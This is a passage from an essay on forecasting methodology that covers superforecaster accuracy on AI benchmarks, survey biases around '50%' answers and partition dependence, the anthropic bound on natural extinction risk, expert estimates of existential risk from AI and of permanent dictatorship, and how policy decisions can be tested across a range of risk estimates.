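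Not every forecast has been far too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median forecasts with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the median forecast was a rise from 24.5% to 60%, and the actual score was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of computer security skills, where the median forecast was 62% and the actual score was 82%.

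### Did reliance on past rates cause the misses?

Superforecasters earned their reputations largely on questions about world affairs, where the status quo often persists. They may have brought the same expectation to AI, which would explain why they gave lower probabilities than the experts and why they were slower to adjust in Steinhardt's experiment.

However, the same people were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, where closer attention to past rates would have helped. General caution about change can't explain errors in both directions. Superforecasters also aren't always the most cautious group about AI. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster in a later study expected AI to overtake human superforecasters on a forecasting test by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert's forecast.

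The choice of past rate also matters. Predicting that OSWorld scores would stay at 24.5% would have missed by much more than the survey's forecast of 60%. A forecaster who extended the recent rate of improvement might have come closer than the survey did. The misses on AI questions may therefore reflect too little reliance on the trend rather than too much reliance on the past. Separate scores for those questions would help settle this, but the Institute's summary compares people with the two simple rules only across all topics.

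Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the tournament included four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, and that neither specialists nor superforecasters persuaded the other group much. But the published scores do not link each error to the reasoning behind it. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* criticizes forecasting projects more broadly for publishing probabilities without the model of the world that produced them. Epoch AI did examine the reasons that a few dozen respondents gave, but could still only guess why their Cybench forecasts were wrong. It is therefore plausible that base rates misled the forecasters on some of the AI questions, but nobody has shown that they did.

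### When "50%" means "I don't know"

Someone who answers 50% in a survey may not mean that the two outcomes are equally likely. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, investigated why surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, produced suspiciously many answers of exactly 50. Their two studies compared letting people write any number with giving them a scale that listed the possible answers. The excess of 50s disappeared when people used the scale. They concluded that some people had written "50" for "fifty-fifty", meaning that they had no idea.

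These answers can distort an average badly. Suppose 800 people give extinction an average probability of 2%, and another 200 write "50%" because they don't know. The average for all 1,000 is 11.6%, nearly six times the average among people with an opinion. If the 800 instead give democracy an average 85% chance of surviving, the same 200 answers lower the overall average to 78%. The distortion is always towards 50%, so it makes unlikely disasters look more likely and probable successes look less certain. A median is less sensitive to these answers but can still shift.

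Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, propose correcting for this by redistributing the excess 50s among the other answers. That requires assuming what the people who gave them would have said if they had thought in numbers, and some of them may have had no view. Researchers can instead ask people what they meant. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, had 1,020 people estimate their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then state whether each answer was a good estimate or whether they did not know the chances. A survey about democracy could easily add the same question.

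The near-50% averages in Tetlock's study seem to have a different cause. His forecasters chose from a scale with eleven listed answers, the kind of format that removed the excess of 50s in the 1999 experiments. The non-experts' answers for North Korea and Pakistan also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, so their averages do not show that most people chose 50%. Any published average near 50% could come from people who are all unsure or from two confident groups that disagree.

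### How the list of outcomes changes the answer

The wording of a question can also draw people towards giving each outcome an equal probability. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich, in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003), asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the following week, and others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The two questions are equivalent, but the first suggests two outcomes (Sunday will be hottest or it won't), while the second suggests seven. Answers to the first were closer to 1/2, and answers to the second closer to 1/7.

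Fox and Robert Clemen found the same pattern in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), for distinct events and for quantities divided into ranges. They suggest that people start by giving each of the n listed outcomes a probability of 1/n and then adjust too little for what they know. The effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

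People in these experiments showed partition dependence without intending to apply the principle of indifference. A simple formula for their answers is

p = λ(1/n) + (1 − λ)q,

where q is what their knowledge alone would lead them to say and λ is the weight on equal shares. Suppose λ is 0.3, a value we chose for illustration. Someone whose knowledge supports an 80% chance that democracy survives will say 71% if the question has two outcomes and 62% if democracy is one of five. The effect is larger for an unlikely event. Someone whose knowledge supports a 1% chance of extinction will say about 16% on a yes-or-no question, but about 4% if extinction is one of ten outcomes on a list.

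An answer of 50% on a yes-or-no question about democracy is therefore hard to interpret. It might be a considered judgement, a way of saying "don't know" or an unadjusted starting point. Researchers could learn more by randomly giving half the respondents two possible outcomes and the other half several. If the average probability of democracy were much lower in the second group, much of the first group's answer must have come from the wording. This ambiguity doesn't discredit a forecaster who explains a 50% estimate, as Aird and Garfinkel did, because others can examine the explanation.

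### How much the tests can settle

The scored forecasts cover far fewer independent outcomes than there are questions. The three new nuclear powers include India and Pakistan, whose tests were closely connected. Seven of the nine border changes involved Ethiopia, Russia or Serbia. The four AI questions probably all reflect one surprise, the rapid improvement of large language models.

A single event could also reverse the ranking of forecasters. In 1997, proliferation experts put the chance that nuclear weapons would be used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and non-experts put it at 13%. None were used, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out in that time, the experts would have had the worse log score, at 3.21 against 2.63. We can't tell from this one outcome whether the experts understood the risk better or were lucky.

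The tests of forecasts about fast technological change cover only about three years, and accuracy over that period may be a poor guide to accuracy over the long run. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views about long-term risks. More of the questions will resolve in 2030. The tests by Treisman and by Morgan and colleagues concern democracy, but they end before any large-scale automation of work.

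A long-range forecast may be impossible to score even after its target date passes. Open Philanthropy points out that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to judge, and that the data needed to check a precise one may no longer exist. Garfinkel allowed for the second problem by making his forecast for 2050 conditional on the survival of the Polity project.

Even perfect records would provide few cases. Suppose democracy survives 80% of upheavals as large as full automation. A forecaster who says 80% would then beat one who says 50% by an average of 0.19 in log score per upheaval. The expected evidence would favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1 only after about 16 independent upheavals.

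## Estimates of existential risk and of permanent dictatorship

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A dictatorship that never ended might count as such a loss, so a forecast about democracy can be part of a forecast about existential risk. Neither outcome has ever happened, so forecasters have no past cases to count. However, they can still use the record of human survival to estimate the risk of extinction from natural causes.

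### A bound on extinction from natural causes

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used how long humans have already survived to estimate an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes. Their estimate covers even undiscovered causes, without needing a list, because our ancestors had to survive them all.

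If the hazard is a constant μ per year, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. With a hazard of 1 in 14,000 a year, they would have had about one chance in a million of lasting that long, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true hazard is almost certainly lower. A hazard of 1 in 87,000 would have given them one chance in ten, so a higher hazard is unlikely. If we start the record with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the one-in-ten bound becomes 1 in 870,000.

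Over a century, the extinction risks from these three hazards are about 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Sevilla and Erdil's version of Laplace's rule gives a similar estimate of 0.05% for the next hundred years, based on 200,000 years of human survival.

The method works well here because the record is two thousand times as long as the century in question. The record of a democracy that has lasted two hundred years is much less informative. By the same one-in-ten standard, we can rule out only hazards above about 1.2% a year, and a democracy facing that hazard would have a 68% chance of breaking down in the next century.

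Other evidence is consistent with the bound. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the highest extinction rate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is about 1 in 560,000 per year. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years.

### What survivors can learn from having survived

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that observed frequencies systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that would destroy all observers, because people can only study the past of a species that has not died out.

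*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the problem with a simple model. Suppose a catastrophe has probability P of happening in some past period, and humans would survive it with probability Q. Among the possible histories in which humans are still here, the share that contain a catastrophe is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, the share is 9%. Survivors who used this share as their estimate of P would underestimate P by a factor of 5.5, a ratio the paper calls the "anthropic overconfidence parameter".

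Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their bound by adding a step, such as the development of language or science, that humans had to complete before they could study their own past. If this step had a constant probability of happening each year, the strictest bound rises only from 6.9 to at most 8.3 in 100,000 a year. This is because if humans typically died out within a thousand years, the few who developed science in time would have done so quickly and would find a much shorter record than ours.

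The bound fails if humans needed nearly 200,000 years to develop science. Anyone able to ask the question would then find a long record of survival, however dangerous the past had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider it implausible that science had to take so long. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing was probably not fixed.

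Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no bias to correct. Suppose a geologist finds s eruptions in n periods, each of which life had a probability Q of surviving. The probability of any such record is

(PQ)^s(1 − P)^(n−s) = Q^s × P^s(1 − P)^(n−s).

When the geologist compares different values of P, Q^s cancels out because it is the same for all of them, leaving the expression for s heads in n coin tosses. The observed frequency is therefore a good guide to P if the record is long enough. Thomas accepts that eruptions look rarer than they are if we consider only the histories with survivors. But life's long survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and the two effects cancel.

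The geologist's own existence may not count as evidence. Thomas compares her with a Martian who watches Earth and would have existed whatever happened there, and argues that both should reach the same estimate. Even if he is wrong, the bound on natural extinction risk holds unless science could only have developed late. The problem hardly arises for democracy, because people usually survive its failures and record them.

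### Risks that earlier humans did not face

The bound covers only risks that have stayed constant or declined over human history, so our ancestors' survival can't be used to estimate the risk from nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite John F. Kennedy's estimate of the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, "somewhere between one out of three and even". By that estimate, even if only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound.

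New conditions could also make old threats worse. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites a warning by the risk researcher Seth Baum that the bound ignores how natural disasters might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilization. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that modern travel could spread a disease that would once have stayed local. The historical record can't settle how much modern conditions have raised the risk. But it does imply that for the yearly risk of extinction from a natural disease to exceed 1 in 1,000, they must have multiplied the old risk by more than 14, or by more than 870 on the most optimistic bound.

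### Fifty-fifty odds of surviving superintelligence

Someone who thinks AI makes the historical record irrelevant might instead start by assuming we know nothing about the outcome. One participant in an online discussion argued that "all bets are off" once transformative AI emerges, so we have no reason to favour human survival over extinction. On this view, the chance of survival is 50% unless someone can claim to know something about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

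Another participant replied by dividing the possibilities differently. If we know nothing about the outcome, we also have no reason to favour any particular number of survivors. If every number from zero to the population of an intergalactic civilization is equally likely, the chance of extinction is almost zero. Even if we cap the number at today's population of about eight billion and count fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction, the chance is about 1 in 1.6 million. If we instead give each person an independent 50% chance of surviving, about half of humanity would live and extinction would again be practically impossible.

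The second participant did not believe any of this and wanted to show that the original argument had the same structure. The first replied that an AI that killed only half of humanity would make little sense, because major forces have often wiped out whole species. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on knowledge of how catastrophes work, so the 50% no longer comes from ignorance.

The second participant also objected that if the odds are 50% whatever we do, no work on AI safety could improve them, and nobody could deliberately make them worse. A believer in fifty-fifty could answer that 50% is only a starting point. But if she would raise her estimate of our chance of survival on hearing that engineers had learned to control such systems, she already has some idea of how AI might cause extinction, and she could use it to choose a better starting point than 50%.

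### The argument that no estimate is good enough for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base their actions on either kind of estimate. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify its reasons, and that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

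- The forecaster can use past cases, as insurers do. Narayanan and Kapoor think that animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents reveal nothing about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
- The forecaster can calculate the probability from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids because physicists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to rare large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance.
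- The forecaster can offer a personal judgement and point to a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

They doubt that a good record would help, because tests of forecasting skill hardly detect exaggerated estimates of rare events. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability and report it, except that one never goes below 1%. If they answer separate sets of questions with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for the accurate one to have a 95% chance of getting the better log score.

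Most of those forecasts are uninformative, though, since the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, we calculate that about 1,100 questions would be enough. A test of that size is feasible for some kinds of rare event, but it would not show that the winner's skill extended to AI. Their objection about the lack of similar cases is therefore stronger than their objection about scoring.

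Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the log score's heavy penalties for overconfidence encourage high estimates. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million will get the best expected score by saying about 0.5%. This estimate is not biased, even though it is far above one in a million, because 0.5% is the probability she should use when deciding what to do.

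Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. One reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident of that. They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. The reader agreed but asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk were high.

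A government that rejects a restriction as too burdensome is assuming that the risk is below some threshold, whether or not it names a number. Karnofsky argues that well-researched estimates of when transformative AI will arrive can be credible even if they involve a lot of guesswork. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this for private decisions, since they object only to using such estimates in public policy. Their demand for a justification is fair, but it applies equally to an official who assumes that the risk is close to zero.

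### Extinction forecasts from 2022 to 2026

The most elaborate attempt to estimate these risks is the 2022 tournament whose short-run questions we discussed earlier. Its organizers counted humanity as extinct if the population fell below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the overall medians. The figures for individual causes come from the comments on that page and from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay.

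| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

Even the superforecasters' 1% is about eleven times the risk that a natural hazard of 1 in 87,000 a year would produce by 2100. Both groups therefore attributed most of the danger to human activity, a risk that the long record of survival does not help us estimate.

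Individual estimates varied widely around the medians. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction risk from AI ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Among experts and superforecasters together, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

The experts may also not have been typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long been interested in existential risk, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually willing to take such risks seriously.

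The format of the question can matter even more. When the Institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the Institute thought the effect was probably smaller for tournament participants, because most of the experts had already thought through their views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Nobody had tested this, and even a much smaller effect could change an estimate of 1% considerably.

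Other surveys have produced higher estimates. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published on AI, in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or an equally bad outcome from advanced AI. In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. People who think the risk is high are more likely to work in these fields, so this figure is not an independent check on their reasoning.

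Another common comparison is the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a 16% risk of existential catastrophe over the next century. Existential catastrophe includes permanent collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction. The blog post *the extinction tournament* treats Ord's figure as an estimate of extinction and notes that it is 16 times the superforecasters' figure. Some of the gap may come from outcomes that the tournament's extinction question left out.

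A later project by the Institute also found that estimates depend on how harm is defined. People sceptical about the danger from AI and people worried about it differed by roughly 20 percentage points on the probability of existential catastrophe from AI. When the question covered a broader range of severe harms over the next thousand years, including very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. The two groups disagreed more about how soon and how completely AI would do great harm than about whether it eventually would.

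The newest figures give the risk separately for different speeds of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 about the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid scenario, by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

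| Median expert's estimate of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The catastrophe in these forecasts could leave billions of people alive, so they are not forecasts of extinction. In the rapid scenario, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause at 15% by 2100.

### When the loss of democracy would be a catastrophe

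None of these extinction forecasts covers a world in which people survive under permanent dictatorship. Aird raised this possibility in the comments on Garfinkel's essay. He wrote that if democracy had a 4-in-5 chance of receding, the result might be indefinite global authoritarianism, which could itself be an existential catastrophe. It might also make other catastrophes more likely, for example by letting a few people impose bad values on later generations.

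Garfinkel agreed that his forecast was bad news for future people. Massacres and famines have been much more common under dictatorships, and democratic governments have stronger reasons to do what people want. But he did not think he was necessarily predicting a dystopia. He pointed out that most people alive today live under dictatorial governments, and that for most of them daily life "doesn't feel like a boot on the face". The average person in Hanoi, he said, does not feel that they are living through a catastrophe. Economic growth could also keep improving people's lives while their political situation got worse.

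Aird replied that a loss can be existential even if life is not miserable. By Ord's definition, a future in which the whole world stayed like present-day Hanoi forever could qualify if humanity could otherwise have achieved something far better. So the two men disagreed mainly about how to value such a future. More data on regimes would not settle that, although we might learn from it whether a decline is likely to be permanent.

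Garfinkel thought democracy would probably bring a wider range of values into decisions with lasting consequences, and that the average dictator has worse values than the average person. But he had not thought very hard about how dictatorship might make bad values permanent.

### Four steps from democratic decline to catastrophe

We can write the route from Garfinkel's forecast to an existential catastrophe as a chain:

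P = g × d × i × v

Here g is the chance that humans still largely govern themselves in a thousand years, d is the chance that democracy recedes if they do, i is the chance that such a decline is irreversible, and v is the chance that an irreversible decline deprives humanity of most of what it could have achieved. A forecaster who gives each step 50% gets 0.5^4, or about 6%, for the catastrophe as a whole, while another might give the whole catastrophe 50% directly. Both could say they are expressing ignorance, but to reach 50% through four equal steps, a forecaster would have to give each one about 84%.

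Using Garfinkel's original 80% for d raises the result from 6% to 10%, and using his revised 65% raises it to 8%. But his forecast covers any substantial decline in the share of people living in democracies, which is much less extreme than an irreversible worldwide loss of democracy. If only one in twenty such declines were irreversible, the result would be 1%.

Chains like this can also make a catastrophe look too unlikely if the probability of each step doesn't assume that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose automation is equally likely to concentrate power permanently or to leave it fairly dispersed, and each of the last three steps has a 90% chance in the first case and a 10% chance in the second. Considered separately, each step has a 50% chance. But if democracy recedes, that suggests power is concentrating, so the chance of the next step rises to 82%, and the chance of the last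 to 89%. With g still at 50%, the chain then gives 18%, compared with 6% if the steps are treated separately.

The chain also describes only one route to catastrophe. If c is the chance of an existential catastrophe in futures where humans no longer govern themselves, the total risk is

(1 − g)c + gdiv.

With each of the four original steps at 50%, the total is 11% if c is 10% and 31% if c is 50%. Humans may stop governing themselves because they have gone extinct, but Aird also described futures in which an AI system is in charge and acts on what people value, so c could be well below 100%.

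Karnofsky's forecast that this may be the most important century uses 50% as a minimum for two of its three probabilities. He gives transformative AI about a two-thirds chance of arriving this century. If it does, he gives at least a 50% chance that humans will soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens too, he gives at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them will be able to build a stable civilization across the galaxy. The probability of all three is therefore at least about 17%, and raising both minimums to 70% would make it about 33%. He chose the 50% minimums because he believes his arguments support them, not because he has no idea.

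### Caplan's estimate for lasting totalitarianism

In a 2008 essay, the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. This is close to the 6% from four steps at 50%, but the two figures describe different events. Caplan's estimate includes governments that eventually fall and ones that don't destroy most of humanity's potential. But a permanent dictatorship could destroy most of that potential without being totalitarian.

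The history of totalitarian regimes would suggest a number much lower than Caplan's 5%. If such a government lasted seventy years on average, about as long as the Soviet Union, and its risk of ending were the same every year, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be less than one in a million. Caplan's estimate therefore depends on future regimes not following the past pattern. He argued that totalitarian regimes had often softened when a new leader took over, and that the example of richer and freer countries had weakened them. New technology might help rulers choose loyal successors, and a world government would have no freer countries to compete with.

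Caplan also said he would lower his estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall over the next thousand years, and raise it to 25% if only one country remained. The difference between these two figures is more useful than the 5%, because people can see whether political power is concentrating long before they can know whether a regime will last a thousand years.

Newer forecasts of authoritarianism concern the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey asked how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, will classify as authoritarian in 2040. Two currently are, China and Russia, and the median expert expected roughly the same number in 2040. If AI progresses rapidly, however, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that there will be at least four, which would mean that two of today's eight largest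 democracies had become authoritarian. This would be a historic decline, but six of the ten could still be non-authoritarian. The forecast is therefore not an estimate of the risk of permanent world dictatorship, which also depends on whether authoritarianism would spread to the rest of the world and become permanent, the most uncertain steps.

### Comparing priors and testing decisions

Karnofsky compares several priors for the claim that this century is the most important, and asks how much evidence he would need to overcome each one. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, the chance that any given century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. He thinks we live unusually early in the history of civilization, and he settles on about 1 in 1,000. To get from there to 15%, the bottom of the range he defends, he needs evidence about 180 times as likely if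 the claim is true as if it is false. His conclusion is less surprising if the starting point is long-run economic history, since one projection from it implies explosive growth between 2043 and 2065.

This comparison shows readers what each argument has to overcome, but Karnofsky chose which priors to include. Averaging them would hide most of the information, because the average of 1 in 1,000 and 20% is about 10%, and it would still be about 10% if the first prior were 1 in a million.

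Reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single number if the forecaster explains what the range measures. The range from 0.25% to 12% for extinction from AI describes disagreement among experts, but a forecaster with imprecise credences might report the same range to describe her own uncertainty.

Putting an explicit weight on a structural break makes an estimate more useful to readers. The 2026 survey's slow and rapid scenarios can serve as the two forecasts in the weighted average we used for American democracy. Someone who thinks slow and rapid progress are equally likely, and ignores anything in between, gets a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance gets 2.8%. Readers can then argue about the speed of AI progress, on which new evidence arrives every month.

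Decision-makers can check whether their choice changes across the range of estimates. Suppose a policy costs C units and would remove a fraction r of the risk p of losing L units. It is worth adopting if p is above C/(rL). The table assumes that L is 10,000 and that r is 0.1 for each policy.

| Cost of the policy | Minimum risk that justifies it | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 6% | If the risk is 25% |
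|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 0.5% | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |
| 50 units | 5% | Reject | Adopt | Adopt |
| 500 units | 50% | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Only the decision about the middle policy depends on which of the three estimates is right. A government could adopt the cheapest policy and reject the most expensive one without deciding which prior is right.

But the effect of a policy may be as uncertain as the risk. If each policy would remove only a hundredth of the risk, the cheapest would be justified only if the risk were above 5%, and the middle one only if it were above 50%. If a policy would increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to do, no estimate of the risk could justify it on these grounds. Finding out what a policy would do may therefore matter more than refining the estimate of p.

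Another reader of their essay pointed out that this is especially difficult for AI. We can estimate the risk from an asteroid if nobody intervenes and compare it with the risk if someone tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. A forecaster who gives a 25% risk should say how much safety work she assumes will happen anyway. Otherwise, a government cannot tell what additional safety work would achieve.

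The result also depends on the size of the loss, L. Some people count every future life that extinction would prevent, however distant, which can make L so large that even a one-in-a-billion risk justifies almost any precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. A decision that stays the same across every estimate of the risk may therefore still depend on a disputed value of L, so it is worth checking the decision across a range of losses too.

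A government unsure about the middle policy can sometimes wait for better evidence, but not if a permanent dictatorship might arrive first. It could start with measures that are easy to reverse, such as dividing command of automated forces among several people. A later government could repeal that rule if the danger turned out to be small, but a dictator who already controlled those forces would have no reason to introduce it.
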